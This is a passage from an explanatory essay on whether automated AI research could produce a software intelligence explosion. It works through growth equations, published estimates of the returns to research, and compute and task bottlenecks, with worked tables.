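With R = 2 and a delay of six months, the extra lead can at most double every six months, or grow fourfold in a year, however much the laboratory spends. Cutting the delay to three months raises the limit to 16-fold. With R = 1.1 and a six-month delay, the lead grows by at most 21 percent a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. (These leads are on Burtsev's logarithmic scale, so the corresponding ratio of efficiencies can grow much faster.)

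Burtsev's simulations show that feedback can speed progress even when R never reaches 1. He uses two illustrative levels, one for artificial general intelligence and a higher one for superintelligence. Without AI feedback, progress reaches them after 24 and 96 years. With weak feedback that keeps R below 1 throughout, it reaches them after 21 and 74 years. With his strongest feedback, it reaches both within five years, less than six months apart. Burtsev chose the 24 years to fit expert surveys, treated six months as a plausible delay, and picked the feedback strength without direct measurements, because none exist, so these results are not forecasts.

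### Laboratories that share improvements

Laboratories also learn from each other through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose each extra unit of improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units at the same laboratory in the next cycle and 0.4 units at the other. Each laboratory alone would have a reproduction number of 0.7, and its improvements would fade. Because they learn from each other, one unit grows to a combined 1.1 units in the next cycle, then 1.21, then 1.33.

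Burtsev proves this for any number of laboratories, assuming no delay. He uses a matrix to list how strongly each laboratory's improvements raise research productivity at itself and at every other laboratory, after allowing for how quickly progress gets harder. The largest eigenvalue of that matrix is the group's reproduction number, the factor by which a shared improvement eventually grows from one cycle to the next.

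He compares three invented arrangements:

| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay (years) | Years to general intelligence | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.4 |

In the open ecosystem, every participant starts with a reproduction number below 1. The ecosystem has the lowest research effort and a longer delay than the closed laboratories, yet it gets from general intelligence to superintelligence in less than half the time. Which is faster depends on the transfer rates Burtsev assumed, and nobody has measured how much of one laboratory's progress reaches the others. A laboratory that examined only its own loop could find a reproduction number below 1 and wrongly conclude that the field as a whole was not amplifying its improvements.

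## Estimate the returns to research

Economists have an equation that breaks a laboratory's growth exponent p into two parts. No one can observe p directly, but records of past research contain some evidence about both parts.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The equation comes from Charles Jones's theory of growth, which he published in 1995. Toby Ord applies it to AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

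dA/dt = θ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of the technology, L is the amount of research labour and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41 percent, because researchers repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, the percentage growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve halves every time A doubles.

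With a fixed staff, the growth exponent is p = 1 − β, so any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. AI labour changes this, because better software supplies more of it. If the imaginary laboratory has a fixed stock of chips C and an algorithmic efficiency of A, its AI labour is L = C·A. Jones's equation then becomes

dA/dt = θ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth law with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. So r plays much the same role as Burtsev's reproduction number.

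The table works through two cases with λ = 1. In both, the laboratory's first doubling takes 8 months.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 2 | 0.8 |
| Growth exponent, p | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.71 | 1.19 |
| Months for ten doublings | 26 | 197 |
| AI researchers after ten doublings | 1,024 times as many | 1,024 times as many |
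| Work needed for a further 1 percent gain | 32 times as much | about 5,800 times as much |

Ideas get much harder to find in both columns. With β = 0.5, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, so the laboratory ends up growing 32 times as fast as it did at the start. With β = 1.25, the difficulty grows faster, and the laboratory's growth slows by a factor of 5.7.

When λ = 1, the total research needed to reach level A is proportional to A^β, as in the model that Roth used. Naam's assumption that difficulty rises with the square of the level corresponds to β = 2, or r = 0.5. But λ = 1 is a high estimate. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns from using more research inputs at once. If λ is lower, β has to be lower too for r to exceed 1.

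### The objection from diminishing returns

There is plenty of evidence that β is above zero. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues studied a range of industries, products and firms and found that research effort was rising while research productivity was falling sharply. For instance, doubling chip density every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Clancy's OECD review of the same title found considerable consensus about what the data show, despite an intense debate.

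Thorstad uses this work against the singularity hypothesis and adds other cases. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch.

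Thorstad argues that AI researchers would also become less productive over time. He grants that they could cope better with how much a modern researcher has to learn, which is one cause of falling productivity. But he argues that the remaining ideas are harder to find because of the problem itself, so they would be harder for a machine to find too. A few steps beyond current knowledge might not be much affected, but he says that even a small rate of decline would compound into a large one over many cycles of self-improvement.

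Defenders can accept nearly all of this, but they reply that in the industries Bloom studied, a better product had no way of creating more researchers. A drug company doesn't double its staff by discovering a better drug, whereas an AI laboratory that doubles its efficiency can double its AI labour. Falling productivity therefore rules out an acceleration only if the work needed for the next doubling grows faster than the workforce. Thorstad's point about compounding applies to the workforce too. In the column with β = 0.5, ten doublings make further progress 32 times as hard but provide 1,024 times as many researchers.

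Moore's law, which Thorstad presents as a prime example of declining productivity, illustrates the reply rather well. From 1971 to 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times at its two-year pace, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times. That gives an r of about 5. If each doubling in density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated steeply. (The researcher count is open to dispute. Erdil and colleagues mention critics who say that the findings change with reasonable changes to how one measures the input, especially for Moore's law.)

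For the American economy as a whole, r looks much lower, at about 0.3. So the evidence that ideas get harder to find does not show whether r is above or below 1 for AI research. Thorstad's objection is strongest against the assumption that β stays constant. Even if r was 2 over the past decade, it could fall below 1 once researchers have found most of the large improvements.

### How to measure r

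Laboratories can estimate r before AI takes over any research, using a period in which people did the work and their number grew. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ·L^λ·A^(−β). If that rate is constant, L^λ and A^β must be growing at the same pace, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Hence

r = λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research labour)

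If the imaginary laboratory's staff doubled four times in some period while its efficiency doubled five times, its r is 5/4, or 1.25. If λ = 1, then β is 0.8, and the growth exponent after automation is 1.2. When research labour grows exponentially, cumulative research grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

This ratio shows which side of the threshold the laboratory is on but not how quickly it would accelerate. Values of λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32 would also give an r of 1.25, but the growth exponent would then be only 1.08. With a first doubling of 8 months, the continuous equation reaches infinity at month 62 with the earlier values and at month 148 with these.

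Separating λ from β requires a period in which labour and technology didn't rise together, and such periods are rare. Erdil and colleagues show that in Bloom's data for the whole American economy from 1948 to 2014, the input and output series have a correlation of 0.974. The 67 yearly observations are only about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent ones.

The same data show how uncertain the link between research and progress is. Productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, so simple division gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues reported about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues fitted a model with random fluctuations and got about 0.25. But when they repeated the fit on 100 simulated data sets, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slowed progress. They conclude that the data alone offer only weak evidence that this measure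 of research affected productivity at all. Anyone who finds so small an effect implausible has to rely on other reasons for believing that research raises productivity. This uncertainty weakens both the case that ideas are getting harder to find and any confident prediction of an explosion based on the equation.

### The published estimates

Software resembles AI research more closely than the whole economy does, and Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each update adds. They also know how much extra computation improves the program's play, so one can convert those points into algorithmic efficiency, at roughly 99 points per doubling. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the tests that volunteers and developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard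 error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1.

They had much less data for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and programs that solve logical formulas. For each area, they combined a single average rate of software progress with a count of the people publishing relevant work. Their median estimates were all above 1, but none was significantly above it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, their own summary of the results, puts more weight on chess because the data are better.

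*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these and later estimates, including those from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which also simulates the result, and *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The figures below are as Tadepalli reports them. The last column converts each central estimate into doubling times, assuming λ = 1.

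| Estimate | Basis | Central value of r | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Model fitted to the chess record | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency doubling times against input growth in several areas | none given | 1–4 | – |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
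| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the falling cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The differences greatly affect the speed of improvement. If the laboratory's first doubling takes 8 months, a thousandfold gain takes about 28 months at the highest central value and more than 13 years at the lowest.

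The rows are also not independent, because several use the same measurements of progress in computer vision, so counting the rows above 1 overstates the evidence. Tadepalli's figure covers only one of the two conditions for an explosion in his model. The other is that AI learns new research tasks quickly enough.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement about r comes from its numerator, the growth rate of efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates for language models from 1.5-fold a year, for the pretraining of small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives an r of about 0.5 with the slowest efficiency estimate and 2.8 with the fastest. In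 Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

The estimates also measure different kinds of efficiency. A laboratory can run more AI researchers when a trained model takes less computation to run. But the computer vision data measure the computation needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples a system needs. A laboratory could get much better at either without being able to run more copies. Tadepalli therefore starts from the falling price of getting a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. After an adjustment for cheaper hardware, that price fell about 3.2-fold a year, but the estimate comes from a few openly available models over a short period and could be as low as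 1.5 or as high as 6.8. Pooling it with three estimates based on training lowers the rate to 2.5-fold a year.

Research effort is just as hard to define. For a chess program, the relevant researchers might be those who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues point out that the narrow group usually grows much faster when a field is new, because it starts from almost nothing. Faster growth in the input lowers the estimate of r. But the narrow group also benefits from the wider field's ideas, which a count of the group's members leaves out.

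### More staff, but also more chips

The most serious problem is that AI laboratories added computing power and staff at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If efficiency triples every year, dividing its growth rate by that of staff, which grows 2.3-fold a year, gives an r of 1.3. Dividing by the growth rate of computing capacity instead gives 0.92. We can't tell from the record which is closer to the truth, because both inputs rose together.

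This could mislead the imaginary laboratory. Suppose its real research effort is the square root of the product of staff and experimental computing power, with λ = 1 and β = 0.8. While people do the research, staff and computing power both double four times, so effort also doubles four times and efficiency doubles five times. The laboratory measures an r of 1.25 and expects an explosion.

Then AI takes over the research while the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency still doubles the AI staff, but effort now rises only by a factor of √2. The growth exponent is 1 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The laboratory had correctly measured the combined returns to staff and chips, but now only the staff grows.

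If better algorithms also reduced the computation needed for experiments, so that each doubling of efficiency let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, effort would double after all and the growth exponent would be 1.2. Epoch AI says that progress elsewhere in software may not reduce that computation by much, and that the simple equation would then overstate the case for an explosion. It also notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas.

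Larger training runs may have helped in another way. Researchers led by Hans Gundlach retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli, the researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on the scale of the models. The rest came from changes that improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might not be able to repeat such gains.

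Cunningham and colleagues accept that finding but offer another explanation. Laboratories had ever more computing power, so they had much more reason to look for algorithms that would use it well than for ones that would improve small runs. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have different incentives, and might find improvements that nobody had looked for. The historical record provides little evidence of how many such improvements exist.

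All these calculations also assume that extra AI labour helps as much as extra human labour. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test that gives some reason to doubt this. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human contributors, who cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up, declined much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and better agents could do better. Still, if a system can no longer find improvements, a million copies of it would add little to research, however cheap they were.

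A laboratory could settle some of this by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measuring how much each achieves. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

### A condition with three factors

L = C·A treats better software purely as a larger number of equally able researchers. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, instead let efficiency raise the capabilities of AI systems, which then raise the productivity of research. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with human labour and chips held fixed, is

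r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

A small improvement in efficiency makes the next model more capable, a more capable model adds to research effort, and the extra effort improves efficiency further. Each of these three responses is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, each pass through the loop produces a larger improvement than the one that started it. When doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, the first two elasticities multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1, where r is the elasticity of efficiency with respect to research effort.

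To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues start from a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. Research effort combines staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. They weight the growth of each input by its share of spending, reasoning that a company minimizing its costs would spend most on the inputs that help most. They don't know these shares, but they assume that running AI researchers still takes up little of the spending. Staff and experimental computing power each grow roughly threefold a year, so effort also triples however spending is split between them, and r is 1.

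Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data, models trained with twice as much computation score about 4.5 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. Their equations define capability as the exponential of the index, so the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency is 6.5.

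They have almost no direct evidence on how strongly research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how strong the response would have to be. With r = 1, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

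That threshold is the familiar one in different units. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, and a 15 percent gain in research effort per point compounds over 4.5 points to roughly a doubling. The arbitrary size of a point doesn't matter, because if points were half as large, a doubling of efficiency would add twice as many and each would need to contribute only half as much.

### Is each point worth 15 percent?

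Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much productivity has risen per point since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey published with another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent.

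At 9 percent, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50 percent, but the required increase is 100 percent. Productivity, compounding continuously, would have had to rise roughly twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think even the 9 percent is probably too high. They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate because staff reported it about themselves. The figure also covers only labour, which is just one of the inputs to research. If engineers write code four times as fast but wait just as long for experiments to finish, the laboratory's output rises less than fourfold.

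A second calculation from their figures supports the same conclusion. They suggest estimating the response of research effort by multiplying the value of an increase in capability, relative to running more copies, by the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems. Older data put the value of capability, in the units used here, between 0.15 and 0.3. For the response to reach 0.15, running AI systems would have to take up about half of research spending if that value is 0.3, and all of it if the value is 0.15. No laboratory publishes this share. The estimate of the value of capability is also out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and models.

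The 15 percent threshold is less certain than the comparison with 9 percent suggests, because it depends on r, which depends on how fast efficiency is improving. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the fastest estimate in their list, and research effort still triples, then r is 2.1. The threshold drops to about 7 percent per point, and 9 percent is enough. But research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Unless efficiency growth has sped up to match, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

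Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought the whole fourfold increase, each of the later points was worth about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Nobody has data that would show whether this happened. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the feedback was probably too weak for self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026 but could become strong enough in the near future.

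## Look for inputs and tasks that do not improve

A laboratory's progress can stop accelerating even if its returns to research (r) are well above 1. The simplest calculations of r treat AI labour as the only input to research, but research also needs data, chips for experiments, and work that AI can't yet do. If one of these is essential and doesn't improve along with the rest, it becomes a bottleneck.

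Cunningham and colleagues give a small example. Suppose that building a model takes two necessary processes, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and that their computing costs add up. Overall efficiency A then satisfies

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

The imaginary laboratory spends half its computation on each process, and its AI can improve only the second:

| Efficiency of the second process | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Second process's share of the cost |
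|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 55% | 1.82 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 1.998 | 0.1% |
| infinite | 50% | 2 | 0% |

Even a perfect second process only doubles overall efficiency, and the gains fade early. As the last column shows, a 1 percent improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent at the start, but by only 0.09 percent once that process is ten times as efficient. The elasticities that determine whether a feedback loop is self-sustaining can fall in the same way, so a loop that is self-sustaining today may later stop being so.

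### How easily one input replaces another

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of chips. σ determines how many more chips per researcher a laboratory will use to keep its costs down. With σ = 2 the ratio of chips to researchers quadruples, and with σ = 0.5 it rises by 41 percent. With σ = 0 it doesn't change, because each researcher needs a fixed number of chips. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

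The usual formula for research effort F, with chips K and labour L equally important at the start, is

F = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table keeps the laboratory's chips fixed and shows how many times faster its research goes as its AI workforce grows:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
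| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, speed cannot rise above 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its original level. The first row repeats the two-process example. With σ = 0.83, this ceiling has little effect when the workforce grows tenfold but a large effect when it grows a millionfold.

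A ceiling on research effort lowers the growth exponent p. In the laboratory with λ = 1 and β = 0.8, p was 1.2 if effort grew in proportion to AI labour and 0.7 if it grew as the square root of AI labour. Effort eventually grows in proportion if σ is above 1, and as the square root if σ is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, effort levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find, and p falls towards 1 − β, or 0.2. The laboratory keeps improving, but each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.7 times as long as the one before.

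### Tasks that stay with people

The underlying result comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018), which starts from an observation the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Sectors where productivity rises quickly, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slower sectors grows. Whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" ultimately limits growth.

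Aghion and colleagues applied this to research. Suppose research consists of many tasks that are complements, and machines can do a fixed share of them. Adding machines helps only up to a limit that depends on how much the human researchers can do. Automating a few more tasks raises that limit once, but if ideas are getting harder to find, it doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the same researchers work on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number of researchers per task grows exponentially. Technology can then grow exponentially with a constant human staff, but it doesn't explode, even though the share of tasks left to people approaches zero.

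In one simulation of a whole economy, machines eventually do almost everything, yet growth stays steady and workers still earn about two thirds of all income. The few remaining human tasks are essential and have become very expensive compared with everything else.

Explosive growth returns if machines can do every research task. In the paper's example of full automation, where the economy also keeps building machines, technology becomes infinite in finite time. Explosive growth can also return without full automation if σ is 1 and machines do enough of the tasks. So a small remainder of human work matters much more when tasks are complements than when they aren't.

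### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

AI might eventually take over the human tasks, but in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed by definition. Laboratories use many of those chips for experiments, because it's hard to know whether a new algorithm works without training a model with it. A larger number of researchers might need fewer experiments if they chose and designed them better, but it's unclear how far this can go.

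Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer it from what AI companies bought. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over that period. They estimated σ from the equation

log(research computing per employee) = constant + σ·log(wage / price of computing)

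The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this evidence, companies switch readily between researchers and chips, and a fixed stock of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu's second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computation, because as a company's models get larger, it may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. To count these experiments, they divided research computing by the computing used to train models. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In economic theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

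Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two answers. The first version has better data. But if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change the estimate, and in fact the estimate changes completely.

Both versions also rely on weak data. No series for research computing was available, so both estimates use a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and apply that ratio to every company in every year. The size of the ratio doesn't affect σ if it stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both estimates. Assuming a constant ratio is a bigger problem for the second version, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed and puts training computation on both sides of the equation.

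Whitfill and Wu report similar results with other samples and measures. For DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, the two estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. But in another check, which calculates computing prices differently, the first estimate drops to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, so σ could be on either side of 1. I think 27 observations are too few to conclude much about whether millions of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

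### How high the ceiling might be

Even if chips and labour are complements, an explosion could go a long way before the ceiling mattered. Epoch AI argued that the ceiling would matter early, citing an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing. It thought a value this low would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had risen tenfold.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), another rough research note by Tom Davidson, turns such estimates into maximum speeds. With equal weights, the manufacturing figure implies that unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about six times faster. Economists' other estimates imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times. Davidson finds a ceiling below ten implausible. He thinks abundant researchers could design much better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more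 from small ones. In his view, factories have no close equivalent.

He also doubts that the manufacturing estimates apply. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would multiply it many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not the effect of workers becoming more intelligent or thinking faster.

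Davidson's most interesting argument is about experiments, which aren't really a fixed input if better algorithms also reduce the compute they need. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier, yet algorithmic progress hadn't slowed.

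That is a good argument against σ = 0. It is weaker against a value like 0.7, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years and could have made up for part of the shortage.

The ceiling also depends on the relative weights of chips and labour. With the manufacturing estimate, it is 5.7 if the two have equal weight, 2.8 if chips have two thirds of the weight, and 16 if they have one third. The weights correspond to shares of research spending, and Tadepalli cites one estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds. If that is right, the ceiling for a given σ is lower than Davidson's figures, which assume equal weights.

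Davidson himself guesses that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, so chips would matter mainly in the later stages. He tentatively puts the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10 to 40 percent, defining an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training computation within a year, without more hardware.

### AI that can do more, and AI that costs less

Tadepalli objects to the simple equation for AI labour for a different reason. The equation treats better software as more researchers of the same quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computation.

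Let L be the number of human researchers, X the amount of AI labour in researcher-equivalents, and α the share of tasks that AI can do. If tasks are complements, research capacity R can't exceed either of two limits:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Suppose the imaginary laboratory has 100 researchers and AI labour equivalent to 100,000 more, but its AI can do only 90 percent of the tasks. With σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli prefers, the second limit keeps research capacity below the equivalent of about 37,000 researchers. This is Baumol's problem again. The tasks left to people set the limit, so making AI labour cheaper doesn't raise it.

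Now suppose the AI can do 99.99 percent of the tasks, but the laboratory's chips can run the equivalent of only 50 researchers. The first limit is then 150. Teaching the AI the remaining tasks would spread the same workforce over more tasks, but wouldn't make it larger. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both limits rise fast enough.

Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return to research. Efficiency returns are similar to r. Capability returns are the number of times the second limit doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Both must be above 1, and long-run growth depends on the lower of the two.

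He estimates capability from METR's time horizon, assuming that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He calculates from the times people needed for METR's tasks that each time the horizon doubles, AI can do about 60 percent of the work still left to people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and leaves out the rest, which came from larger training runs that a fixed stock of chips wouldn't allow.

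| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The capability estimate of 3.45 is high, but it depends on very few long tasks. Only 15 of the tasks with measured human times took more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. If Tadepalli had fitted the distribution from one hour upwards, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 30 percent of the remaining work instead of 60, and capability returns would be about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, the lowest value he considers, has a similar effect. Both changes together would lower the figure to about 0.5. His simulations draw from ranges that include such values, which is why their median is well below 3.45.

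### What the 49 percent means

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 49 percent of them, efficiency and capability returns were both above 1, so an explosion followed. Only efficiency returns fell short in 37 percent, only capability returns in 7 percent, and both in another 7 percent. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of the simulations, a result he considers more robust than the 49 percent.

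The largest source of uncertainty is again how fast AI becomes more efficient. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The growth of research labour comes second, accounting for 11 percent of the uncertainty, and no other input accounts for more than 2 percent.

The 49 percent is the share of simulations that explode when the inputs come from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Other reasonable choices would change it. For example, central efficiency returns would have been about 1.26 instead of 1.07 if he had left out the very low estimate of efficiency growth that counts only gains independent of a model's scale. If he had counted chips for experiments as a research input, they would have been about 0.8.

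The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied can't occur in it. This makes an explosion look easier. Other omissions make one look harder. In the model, AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task. People also always keep some of the tasks in the model, whereas full automation would remove the second limit. I can't tell what the net effect of these omissions is, and a more precise percentage from the same model wouldn't help.

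### Temporary growth spurts

Bottlenecks may not limit progress at first. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely help more with some parts of building a model than with others, causing "growth spurts" in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

Take the laboratory with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, whose r is 2. In one case its AI can improve the whole process of building a model. In the other it can improve the part that makes up 99 percent of the cost, and the last 1 percent stays as it is. The first doubling of overall efficiency takes 8 months in both cases:

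| Overall efficiency rises from | Months if AI improves everything | Months if AI improves 99 percent of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 to 4 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 4 to 8 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 8 to 16 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 16 to 32 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 32 to 64 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 64 to 128 | 1.0 | never |

An observer could hardly tell the two cases apart for the first three doublings. In the second case, growth is fastest when efficiency has risen 25-fold, and efficiency never reaches 100 times its starting level. The curve therefore has no singularity, but a 64-fold gain in just over two years would still be dramatic.

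The spurt would continue if AI learned to improve the last 1 percent. As that part became the main bottleneck, the laboratory would have strong reason to assign its researchers to it. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reasonably expect research to remove many bottlenecks this way, but not physical limits or a fixed number of chips.

Some parts of the process can also improve only a little. If kernels, the programs that run calculations on the chips, now use 50 percent of the chips' capacity, no amount of research can make them more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster. It may help less with new model architectures, which take many resources to test. A laboratory that wanted to know whether it was in a spurt could record which parts AI was improving and what share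 of the total cost came from the other parts.

### Better at AI research, but not at everything else

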